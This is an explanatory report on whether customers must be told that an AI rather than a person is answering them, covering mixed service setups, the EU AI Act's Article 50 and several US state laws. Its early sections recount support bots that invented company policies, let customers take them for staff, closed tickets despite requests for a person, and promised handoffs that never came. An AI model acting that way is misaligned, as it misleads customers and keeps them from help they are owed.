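# Telling customers whether an AI or a human is answering: law, evidence and practice in mixed customer service

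## How customer service mixes AI and human agents

Customer service is the work of helping a company's customers, for example by explaining a bill, resetting a password, taking a complaint or giving a refund. Companies have been automating parts of it for decades. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis, sorts the chatbots now in use into three types. Menu-based bots give the customer a series of buttons to choose from. Rule-based bots search a message for keywords and return a stored answer. AI-driven bots, or AI agents, use language models to generate a new reply to each message, by text or voice. Many companies use AI agents alongside human agents, who may be employees or contractors. In such a mixed service, the customer may be unable to tell whether an AI or a human wrote a given message.

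In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, noticed that the program logged them out when they switched between devices. When they asked customer support why, "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). eWeek quotes the email as presenting "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was an AI agent that had made it up. Several customers received the same explanation, according to a New York Times report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*.

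Customers therefore wrongly believed that the company had changed its terms and that a member of staff had told them so. Many programmers work on more than one machine, and the news spread quickly on Reddit and Hacker News, where some users said they were canceling. Michael Truell, a cofounder, then apologized on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was looking into a bug behind the logouts. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, blamed Cursor's failure to tell users that Sam was a bot.

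Cursor's support emails have since carried a plainer name. In *How to get a human reply*, an undated thread on Cursor's forum, customers describe replies from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant". Nobody in the thread mistakes the assistant for a person, but customers complain that they cannot reach one. One customer had opened three tickets in about ten days, and the assistant had answered and closed all three, even when the customer asked directly for a transfer. The thread cannot show how often this happens, because a support forum attracts people whom support has failed. It does show that a company can label its AI clearly and still leave customers unable to reach a person.

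### The five arrangements

Companies combine AI and human agents in five main ways.

When a customer writes to or calls an AI-only service, the AI agent looks up help articles and perhaps the customer's account, replies, and closes the case. The company offers no way to reach a person, or hides the option so well that customers don't find it.

In AI first with handoff, an AI also answers first. The conversation moves to a human agent when the customer asks for one, when the software detects that it is failing, or when the company reserves the subject for people. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot of the Swedish payments company Klarna in 2024, found that it recited the documentation and quickly passed him on, working "basically as a filter to get to customer support". Some customers have more trouble reaching a person. In the forum thread *Are the email addresses published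 by Cursor not manually processed?*, one reply advises customers to ask for human review in the subject line or body of the email. It says that this may take a few rounds, but that a human agent will take over if the customer has described the issue well. The customer who had asked the question answered that several emails had brought replies only from AI assistants. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, another customer recalls that Sam promised to connect them to a human, but that nothing came afterward.

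With AI-drafted replies, a human agent receives the customer's message along with a proposed answer. The agent accepts, edits or discards the draft, then sends the reply under a human name. The agent may rewrite the whole draft or approve it with a single click, and the customer sees no difference. Customers sometimes guess wrongly about who is answering. Harvard D3, the university's digital research institute, describes a study of a service in which a bot answered first and AI-assisted human agents took over. When the agents replied too quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to the bot.

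A hidden human operator writes or corrects replies that appear to come from an AI agent, perhaps because the software's answer is uncertain or because the product does not yet work as advertised. Any deception lies in presenting a person as an AI, rather than the reverse. Regulators have acted against companies over hidden operators. Customers may also disclose a debt or an illness that they would not mention to a stranger, because they believe only a machine will read it.

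In the last arrangement, a human agent handles the hard part, such as a disputed identity check, and then returns the customer to the AI agent to give an address or confirm a delivery date. This can also happen unintentionally, when a human agent closes a ticket and the customer's next message in the same thread goes to the AI agent. A customer who was talking to a person a minute ago can reasonably assume that the same person is still answering.

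| Arrangement | Who composes the words | Who sends them | Who can grant a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | AI agent | AI agent | The AI agent, if the company has given it that power; otherwise nobody in the conversation |
| AI first with handoff | AI agent, then human agent | AI agent, then human agent | The AI agent up to its limit, then the human agent up to theirs |
| Human agent sending AI-drafted replies | AI, with whatever edits the human agent makes | Human agent | The human agent, up to their limit |
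| AI agent with a hidden human operator | The operator, wholly or in part | The company's system, under the AI agent's name | Depends on the system's permissions; the operator may be able only to write |
| Human agent who returns the customer to the AI | Human agent, then AI agent | Human agent, then AI agent | The human agent until the return, afterwards only the AI agent |

The right-hand column depends on settings in the billing system, where the company sets what each account may do and up to what amount. An AI agent with access to that system can pay out money that a junior human agent cannot, but without access it can only discuss a refund, not grant one.

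### How much of the work AI does

Few published percentages show how customer service work is divided between AI and human agents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that 80% of companies were using chatbots for customer service in 2025 or planning to. That figure comes from a vendor's blog and includes companies that had not yet started using a chatbot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), written about the same bill two months later, relies on a 2022 forecast by the research firm Gartner that chatbots would be the main service channel for roughly a quarter of organizations by 2027. The two numbers differ mostly because the first covers any current or planned use, while the second covers only organizations where chatbots are the main channel. Neither gives the proportion of conversations that an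 AI agent finishes alone.

Cursor's maker has a figure closer to that, but for its own employees. In December 2025 Truell said that an internal AI help desk handled 80% of their support tickets, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*. The figure should not be applied to customer service, because an employee's laptop problem is a different kind of request from a customer's billing dispute.

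Klarna has published more than most companies and has publicly changed course. In 2024 it said that its chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 human agents. That December it announced that it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in organizing the service and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers must know that there will always be a human if they want one. The reported changes were modest, although headlines treated them as a retreat from AI. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna had taken on two freelance agents and was piloting a scheme that let people anywhere in Sweden choose their own hours. It was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first".

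One later explanation of the about-face is too simple. An executive quoted by Goldman dated it to February 2025 and attributed it to complaints about the chatbot's hallucinations, confident inventions like the policy Sam made up. But Siemiatkowski himself attributed it to cost-cutting, and Orosz had praised the bot for not hallucinating.

By November 2025, Klarna was claiming more for its AI agent than it had before the supposed retreat. On the third-quarter earnings call, Siemiatkowski said the agent did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Computer Weekly reported that Klarna's total workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 to below 3,000. The 853 figure is the company's own conversion of workload into jobs, and we can't use it to calculate the AI's share of customer service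 work without knowing how many human agents still answer customers.

Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the AI agent as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an AI agent that could not handle complicated questions. Both accounts can be true. If the AI agent keeps the simple cases and passes the rest to human agents, its ratings come from people asking about a payment date, while the human agents' ratings come from people in the middle of a dispute. Equal scores would then be weak evidence of which agent would do better with the same customer.

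Klarna's stated position in 2025 was that AI answers first and a human is available on request. Siemiatkowski has talked about promising customers "a human connection". ITPro described this approach as "VIP" service and somewhat dreaded it, expecting customers to have to get through a series of automated menus before reaching a person. Klarna is also extending AI to other tasks. Its press release *From returns to restaurant bookings* (November 17, 2026) announced a waiting list for a personal assistant that works over WhatsApp and iMessage.

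Other companies have pulled back further. McDonald's spent three years on AI order-taking at its drive-thrus, then ended it after mistakes that included an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Ivanova also reports an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which found that one AI project in four had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole enterprise. The survey covers AI projects of every kind, so it is only loosely relevant to customer service.

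Customers' accounts suggest that they are usually handed off to a human. The Assembly committee cites an Ipsos survey, dated 2024 in one place and 2025 in another, in which 85% of respondents said they usually needed a human to solve their problem and 35% said that chatbots solved problems effectively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, though only 16% of that group would wait eleven minutes or more. These answers concern the chatbots of 2024 and 2025, many of which relied on menus and keyword searches, and today's AI agents are much more capable. In July 2025, three months after the AI support agent Sam invented a policy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve official that AI support "does not make mistakes".

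### Who speaks, who decides, who is responsible

Suppose a customer finds an $80 fee on her account that she believes she does not owe. She opens the chat window on the company's website, where an AI agent finds the charge and explains the terms behind it. She says she never agreed to those terms and asks for a person, so the AI agent hands the conversation to a human agent. Software drafts a sympathetic reply for him. He changes one sentence, sends it, and enters a refund request in the billing system. An automated rule blocks refunds on charges more than thirty days old, and hers is thirty-four days old, so the system rejects the request in less than a second and he cannot override it. The drafting software then writes a message saying that after review the company cannot return the fee, and he sends it.

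The customer first heard from an AI agent, then from a human agent who sent words that were mostly not his own. Neither made the decision, which came from a rule that someone in the company had approved long before she complained. Nobody weighed her argument about the terms, but she will probably conclude that a person considered her case and turned her down. Responsibility for the decision is a separate question, and knowing who typed the message or wrote the rule does not settle it.

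People tend to confuse these questions, so an honest answer to one can mislead them about another. A notice that read "You are now chatting with a member of our team" would be true of her second conversation, but it would strengthen her mistaken belief that this person had judged her claim. Legal definitions can easily leave the same ambiguity. The California bill defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support as the business's employee, contractor or representative. It does not mention authority to settle anything, so the man who could not refund her $80 fits the definition.

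The Cursor incident raises the same questions of who spoke, who decided and who was responsible. An AI agent was speaking, and customers took it for a person. Nobody had decided on a one-device rule, because the logouts were a bug. In Kozyrkov's view, AI cannot take responsibility for its own mistakes, so the company must, and Truell's apology was consistent with that. By contrast, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the bot had told a customer, but it still had to pay the customer $880.

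## When European Union law requires disclosure

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has governed whether a company must tell customers that an AI agent is answering them. According to the *Article 50* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. Most of the detail comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on July 20, 2026.

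The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they will probably still shape enforcement. The law firm William Fry, in *Part 1* (2026), its commentary on the draft, expects national authorities to follow the Guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure. Article 50(1) had no grace period, so an AI agent running since 2024 needed its notice from August 2.

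### The four elements

The duty covers a system only if it is an AI system, its provider intends it to interact with others, and it interacts directly with a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or a program.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. The European Commission excludes traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick answers. The Act therefore covers AI-driven chatbots but not a plain menu of buttons. A bot that searches messages for keywords is harder to classify. In an older set of questions and answers, the Commission counts as AI some systems that reason from expert-written rules, using operations such as searching and matching. A simple table of keywords and stored replies probably infers nothing, but a company with an elaborate rule-based system cannot assume that the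 Act doesn't cover it.

Interaction means a two-way exchange with what the European Commission calls a "genuine conversational or responsive character". One question and one answer are enough, and either side can start. An AI agent's email about a late payment counts if the customer can reply and get an answer from the agent. A form that only collects feedback does not count.

The interaction is direct when the AI system itself communicates with the customer, usually in real time or close to it. Phone and email qualify, and the Commission's examples include customer support and complaints management. The duty does not cover tools that only support the conversation, such as automated translation, call transcription and decision-support systems that the customer cannot interact with.

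Natural persons include people at work, so a purchasing clerk who writes to a supplier's AI agent must get the same notice as a consumer. Article 50(1) requires only this notice, and any right to a human agent depends on other EU rules.

### Who has to give the notice

Article 50(1) binds the provider, the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer, which uses the system under its authority, has no duty under Article 50(1). This division makes sense because the law regulates how the system is designed. A vendor that sells one chatbot to a thousand shops can build the notice in once, and the European Commission expects the notice to reach everyone who uses the system, whoever the deployer is.

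A company that runs a chatbot under its own name can be both provider and deployer. The Commission's example is an organization that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service for its own use. A company also becomes a provider if it modifies another firm's system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts the result into service under its own name. Using someone else's language model does not shift the duty to the model's developer, because Article 50 applies to systems rather than models, as Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* points out. Klarna is therefore the provider of its OpenAI-based chatbot if it developed the chatbot or had it developed.

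A business that simply uses a vendor's ready-made chatbot is usually a deployer, according to Law & More's *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*. Many companies do more than that. They rent a chatbot, load their own help articles into it, give it a name such as Sam and add their own logo. This branding suggests that the company is the provider, but a provider must also have developed the system or had it developed, and the Commission does not settle how much configuration counts as development.

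Talkative, which sells contact-center software, says that it is the provider and its customers are the deployers. *AI Act*, by another vendor, botBrains, accepts the duty to disclose wherever botBrains controls what the user sees, such as in its chat widget, but says that customers take on the duty when they connect the agent to their own email or ticketing system. Unless connecting the agent makes the customer a provider, that position is hard to reconcile with Article 50(1), which gives deployers no such duty. Each side could easily leave the notice to the other. A contract can settle who does the work and who pays for it, but it cannot change whom the law holds responsible. *Show your work* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, likewise says that companies cannot shed the obligation by outsourcing the technology.

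Providers outside the EU have the same duty if they put the system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output, although incidental or unforeseeable use alone does not trigger it. An American software company whose AI agent answers German subscribers therefore needs a notice. Article 50 also gives deployers separate duties. For example, a company that uses software to infer anger from callers' voices must tell callers that the software is running.

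### Replies that AI drafts and a person sends

In a consultation draft that preceded the Guidelines, the European Commission (2026) treated interaction with AI as indirect when customer service representatives use AI tools to help them communicate. A company could have read this to mean that it could avoid the duty to disclose just by having a person press "send" on the AI's messages.

The final Guidelines make this much harder. The European Commission kept the exclusion but added that companies should not use the mere possibility of human intervention or review to avoid disclosure. If a service blends AI-generated replies with human-curated content, the customer must be told which outputs are AI-generated, unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them "as the main interlocutors", meaning the people the customer is mainly dealing with.

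A human agent might approve each draft two seconds after it appears. He sends the messages, and customers see his name and can write back to him, but it is doubtful whether he has properly reviewed anything. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, he has read about eight words of a sixty-word reply, and he has certainly not opened the customer's account to check whether the reply is true.

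The European Commission defines human review for Article 50(4), but does not define proper review for customer service. Under Article 50(4), a publisher may leave AI-written text on matters of public interest unlabeled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking and cursory approval do not count, and the publisher loses the exception if AI changes the substance after sign-off. DLA Piper reads the standard as also requiring that the reviewer have enough time and information to judge the text, and real authority to reject it.

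The two-second approval does not meet that standard. An authority might accept a lighter check in customer service, because a chat message reaches one reader rather than the thousands a published article reaches, but even a light check requires the agent to read the message.

Approval speed is only a clue to whether an agent has checked a draft, however. An agent can check "Yes, we are open until six" in two seconds, but one who does not know the refund terms cannot properly check a draft about refunds even in a minute. An auditor could compare approval times with the length of the drafts, count how many drafts agents send unchanged, and plant errors in test drafts to see whether agents catch them.

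The rule is also awkward for software vendors. As providers, they must supply the notice, but whether a particular reply needs one depends on how carefully the deployer's staff work, which vendors cannot see or control very well. The Commission offers no solution. A vendor could attach an AI label to every draft by default and let agents remove it only after confirming that they had checked the content, but hurried agents would soon click through that confirmation too.

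Article 50(1) does not apply when a company presents human operators as an AI, because the company is not concealing an AI. Consumer law covers the company's false claim about the service.

### When the AI is obvious

A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. The standard comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer. The provider must show that the exception applies.

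To rely on the exception for obvious AI, the European Commission expects the provider to work out who is likely to use the system, including people it was not designed for but who can easily reach it. The provider then considers how informed and attentive an average member of that audience is, and expects less if the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Finally, the provider judges whether such a person would recognize the AI from its voice, writing style, profile picture and setting. The exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left".

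Helpdesk chatbots usually fail this test. The Commission lists them among its examples of AI that is not obvious, because customers may take the replies for a human's. Anyone can open a shop's chat window, including people who know little about AI. Customers also expect to reach staff at a helpdesk, and in a mixed service they sometimes do. A customer may know that companies use chatbots and still be unable to tell whether one wrote a given message. Even expertise may not help much. Cursor's customers were programmers who used an AI product, and they still took its support bot, Sam, for a person.

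Some internal support desks do qualify. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant, for instance for IT support, used by trained employees who understand AI and know they are using it. The help desk that Cursor's maker built for its own staff would probably fit.

The Commission's reading is open to challenge. The Commission says a provider cannot rely on the exception if the public can use the system and includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious, which describes nearly every consumer service. But Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably attentive person, not the least attentive customer, and a company could argue in court that the Commission's reading leaves almost no cases where the exception applies. Few companies have much reason to try, since a one-line notice costs less than proving that it was unnecessary. When the draft guidance came out, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent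 Masons also thought it would be of limited practical use to non-specialists, and gave the assessment of obviousness as an example.

In its final text, the European Commission says that providers must also ensure that an AI agent discloses that it is an AI when a customer asks or seems confused. In the draft, it only encouraged them to do so.

### AI agents that contact people on someone's behalf

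The European Commission uses "AI agent" more broadly than customer service companies do. The term includes software that books appointments, negotiates contracts or handles correspondence, and that may contact people who never chose to use it. The Commission says such software must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a lender's voice agent phones a customer about a missed payment, it has to identify itself as an AI and name the lender.

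The disclosure rule also protects companies' own staff. Suppose a customer tells a personal assistant app to get her a refund, and the app writes to a shop's helpdesk. If a human agent reads the message, the app must identify itself as an AI acting for her, because the Commission expressly includes people who represent a legal entity among those who must be informed. If the shop's AI agent handles the request and no human is meant to see the exchange, Article 50(1) requires no notice.

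Providers often cannot predict whom such software will contact. When they cannot, the Commission wants them to design and instruct it to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The software should also identify itself as an AI to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization.

The duty to name the person or company behind the software has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. The naming duty was not in the draft, and Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. A court could conclude that the Commission has gone further than the law.

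### The $80 fee, stage by stage

Suppose that the customer who disputed an $80 fee lives in the EU. The Act would treat the stages of her complaint differently.

| Stage | Notice under Article 50(1)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent explains the charge | Yes | It answers her directly, and a helpdesk chatbot is rarely obvious |
| The human agent edits a sympathetic draft and sends it | No, if he properly reviewed it | He is then her main interlocutor |
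| An automated rule rejects the refund | No | A fixed thirty-day limit infers nothing, and she does not interact with it |
| The human agent sends the drafted refusal | Yes, unless he properly reviewed it | Pressing "send" is not a review |

In the second stage, the human agent changed one sentence, which suggests he read the draft but does not prove he checked the rest. The refusal is a bigger problem because the words "after review" are misleading. An agent who properly reviewed the message should notice this and delete them. If he sends it unread, the customer should receive a notice that AI generated it.

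Article 50(1) does not require the company to tell her that a rule made the decision, though data protection law and the Act's high-risk rules cover some automated decisions.

### Fines and enforcement

A provider that breaches Article 50(1) risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. In July 2026, lawmakers extended this rule to small mid-caps, the next size up, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

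Authorities set the actual fine by considering factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional or negligent. A provider can break the rule without meaning to deceive anyone.

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. A retailer that builds a chatbot on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority, while a model developer's own support chatbot would normally come under the AI Office. Lawmakers left most deployers under national supervision in the recitals to the July amendments (Council of the EU, 2026).

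Anyone who believes that a provider has broken the rule can complain to an authority. Consumer organizations can also enforce the AI Act through representative actions on behalf of many customers. Chatbot providers have no approved checklist to cite in their defense. The EU's code of practice covers the marking and labeling of AI-generated content, and for Article 50(1) the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lets companies choose adequate measures, taking the Guidelines into account.

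### Misleading customers under consumer law

Consumer law still applies alongside the AI Act, and it binds the company that deals with the customer whether or not that company is the AI's provider. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company may not mislead consumers about the main characteristics of a product or service through what it says or leaves out. A company breaches this rule only if the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken, including whether to exercise a right under a contract.

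The Consumer Rights Directive also requires companies to describe a service's main characteristics before the customer signs up. If the service itself is AI-driven, such as a subscription to a virtual coach, the European Commission considers that the company may have to disclose this before the sale, even if the AI would be obvious to customers once they used the service.

These rules matter most to a company that rents a vendor's chatbot, because a company that is only the deployer has no duty of its own under Article 50(1). But it may have unlawfully misled a customer if it gives the chatbot a human name and photograph and she drops a claim because she thinks a member of staff has assessed it. An authority would have to show that the deception was likely to affect a customer's decision, which Article 50(1) does not require.

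In the fee dispute, the words "after review" could be unlawful even if a human agent had written them. A customer who believes that someone has considered her argument may stop pursuing the $80.

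## When laws in the United States and elsewhere require disclosure

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's Article 50(1). Whether a company there must tell customers that an AI agent is answering depends mostly on the customer's state. In California it depends on what the company intended, in Maine on what a reasonable customer would believe, and in Utah usually on whether the customer asked. Texas and Colorado have AI laws that don't apply to an ordinary shop's chatbot. Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, while the state laws put it on the company that uses the bot, so a shop in Maine that rents a vendor's chatbot is itself responsible for the notice.

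### California's intent test

California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect on July 1, 2019. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls it the first of its kind in the country. A prosecutor has to prove every element of a violation.

To be liable under California's law, a company must have used a bot to communicate online with someone in California. The text that CalMatters reproduces defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the posts "are not the result of a person". "Online" covers public-facing websites and applications, so voice agents on phone lines fall outside the law, and email support may too. The company must have intended to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* also requires that it did so "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person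 about the content of the communication". The company must have meant the deception to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. A company that discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

The requirement to deceive someone about the content narrows SB 1001 most. A shop could give its bot a woman's name and photograph purely so that customers take it for a member of staff, and it would not break the law if the bot described the goods truthfully. Cursor's AI support agent, Sam, would probably not have broken the law either, because nobody at the company knew that Sam's emails were false, and the emails explained a logout rather than selling anything. Soon after the law passed, the lawyer Schwartz (2019) pointed to "significant limitations" in the prohibition and thought it would leave public-service bots largely unaffected.

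The law is also hard to apply to mixed services. If human agents write many of the messages from an account called "Support", its posts are not "substantially all" automated, even if a particular customer heard only from the AI. The definition of "person" is odd too, because it includes companies and other legal entities, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A defendant could argue that whatever its chatbot posts is the result of a person, namely the company. A court would probably reject this reading because the law would then cover almost nothing.

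An early version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), applied to anyone who used a bot to mislead people in California, without limiting the subject to sales and votes. It also would have required online platforms to take reports of undisclosed bots, respond quickly and report regularly to the Attorney General, but lawmakers removed those duties before passage. A later attempt to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), passed the Assembly but stalled in committee that August. California's AB 1609 and a rule proposed in New York City combine disclosure with access to a person.

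SB 1001 gives customers no right to sue, according to Perkins Coie, but the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law.

### How New Jersey dropped intent

New Jersey's bill began as a near copy of California's law. On November 14, 2019, a Senate committee deleted wording that included the intent to mislead and the purpose of knowingly deceiving, and the bill became law without it two months later. The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2019, Chapter 486* (2020) shows the deleted words in brackets. The summary at the end of the act still describes a ban on using bots "to deceive", so anyone who reads only the summary will expect an intent test that the law doesn't contain.

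The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 486* bars a company from using an online bot to communicate with someone in the state "in connection with the sale or advertisement" of merchandise or real estate unless the company discloses the bot at the outset. This applies whether or not the bot's statements are true. The legislature also tightened the definition of a bot to require that its posts not be "directly generated by a live natural person", so a company cannot argue that it counts as the person behind them.

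For customer service, the important words in the act are "in connection with". They plainly cover a customer who asks about sizes before ordering a coat, but a court could go either way on one who complains six months later that the zip has broken, because that complaint is about a past sale. The company's position is weaker if the bot offers a replacement or store credit, because the bot is then proposing another transaction. The act does not define merchandise, so it is also unclear whether a software subscription counts.

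The penalty is $2,500 for a first offense, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that. If a court treated every conversation without the required disclosure as a separate offense, the penalties for 100 conversations would total $987,500. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop the practice.

### Maine's reasonable consumer

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) has the broadest disclosure rule for ordinary customer service among these state laws. Whatever its motives, a company may not use a chatbot or any other computer technology in trade with a consumer in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly and conspicuously notifies them that they are not. The law defines a chatbot as any software that simulates human conversation in text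 or sound, which includes phone agents and can include rule-based bots that the EU's AI Act leaves out.

Maine's rule resembles the EU's exception for obvious AI, but in Maine whoever brings the case must show that the chatbot could mislead, while in the EU the provider must give notice unless it can show that the AI is obvious. A menu of buttons needs no notice under either rule. A bot called ShopBot with a cartoon robot face might need no notice in Maine but still need one in the EU.

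A mixed service can start to mislead a customer partway through a conversation, when a human agent hands the customer back to the AI agent in the same chat window. A single notice above the first message may not be enough, because the statute covers how the company uses the chatbot.

Failing to make a required disclosure counts as a violation of Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Attorney General can sue under that act, and so can a customer who bought something for personal use and lost money as a result of the violation. The act allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each intentional violation.

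### Utah's duty to answer when asked

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous" request. "Am I talking to a real person?" qualifies, but "You sound like a robot" might not. A customer who writes "get me a human" has asked for a transfer rather than for information about who is answering.

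Utah requires some professionals to disclose their use of AI without being asked. The duty applies only in high-risk interactions, and only to people in occupations that the state's Department of Commerce regulates and that require a license or state certification. High-risk interactions include those in which the AI collects health, financial or biometric data, or gives legal, medical or financial advice that a person could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. An accountant whose AI agent advises clients on their taxes would have to disclose it, in writing before a chat or aloud at the start of a call. The duty would not cover a shop's refund bot, even if it collects financial data, because the shop is not practicing a licensed occupation.

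Utah lawmakers narrowed both duties in 2025. Before then, the duty to disclose on request also covered dealings between businesses and with employees, and the duty to disclose in advance covered all uses in certain regulated fields, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The definition of "supplier" remains broad. It includes those who enforce consumer transactions, such as debt collectors, even if they never deal with the customer directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

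The definition of generative AI covers only systems that produce unscripted replies "with limited or no human oversight". If a human agent reads and corrects each AI-drafted reply, the duty to disclose probably does not apply. If the agent approves each draft in two seconds, the oversight looks limited, and the company would be unwise to let him deny that AI is involved.

An on-request duty is weak because the most thoroughly deceived customers, like Cursor's, have no reason to ask. Utah still gives companies a reason to disclose unasked, because a company cannot face enforcement under these disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout the interaction. Otherwise, the state's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation or go to court to make the company give up money it made. A company also cannot use the defense that its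 AI made a false statement under the consumer laws that the division enforces.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have imposed a general duty on companies to tell consumers that they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious, but the state replaced the act before the duty took effect. Lawmakers first postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). A federal court hearing a challenge to the act then temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed the replacement on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

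The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from January 1, 2027, and has no general rule about chatbots. It covers software that materially influences a "consequential decision" on matters such as loans, insurance, housing, jobs and health care. It expressly excludes "customer service triage" and the communication of decisions. It also excludes conversational tools that nobody sells or configures for consequential decisions, if a usage policy forbids that use.

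Where the act does apply, it requires notice about the decision, not about who is answering the customer. A lender, for example, must tell an applicant that automated technology will influence the result, and a prominent notice or link near the point of interaction is enough. If the lender turns her down, it must explain the technology's part in the decision within thirty days. She could learn that software helped reject her loan and still not know whether the "Emma" who told her so was a person. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company sixty days to fix the problem, and penalties can be up to $20,000 per violation.

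Since January 1, 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has required government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, even if it would be obvious. Health care providers must disclose AI that they use in a patient's care. The notice must be in plain language, but it can be behind a hyperlink. Private retailers have no such duty, so a department store's refund chatbot does not need a notice.

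### Why companion-chatbot laws exempt customer service

In 2025 and 2026 several states passed laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. These laws often require disclosure, but most do not cover helpdesks. California's law exempts bots used only for customer service, and New York's has a similar exemption.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires operators to estimate users' ages, stop the AI from simulating emotional dependence with minors and prepare for conversations about suicide. Operators must also tell users repeatedly, and whenever they ask, that they are interacting with AI, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note, *HB 26-1263* (2026). These duties start on January 1, 2027. They make sense for an app that teenagers use for companionship,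 but applying them to customer service would require a shop to estimate the age of every customer who used its chatbot to return a purchase.

An April draft from the Colorado General Assembly excluded software "primarily designed" for commercial help, including returns and customer support. BillTrack50's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), a summary of the signed act, still lists an exception for commerce-related assistance. The exact wording of these exemptions matters to companies with chatty support bots. An exemption for bots "primarily" for customer service allows some small talk, but a bot that is exempt because it is used "only" for customer service may lose its exemption if customers start returning for companionship.

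The exemptions leave a gap. A state can require a companion app to remind users that it is software, even though most of them chose it for that reason, while letting a helpdesk use AI without telling customers who expected a person.

### What federal law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which includes a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove intent.

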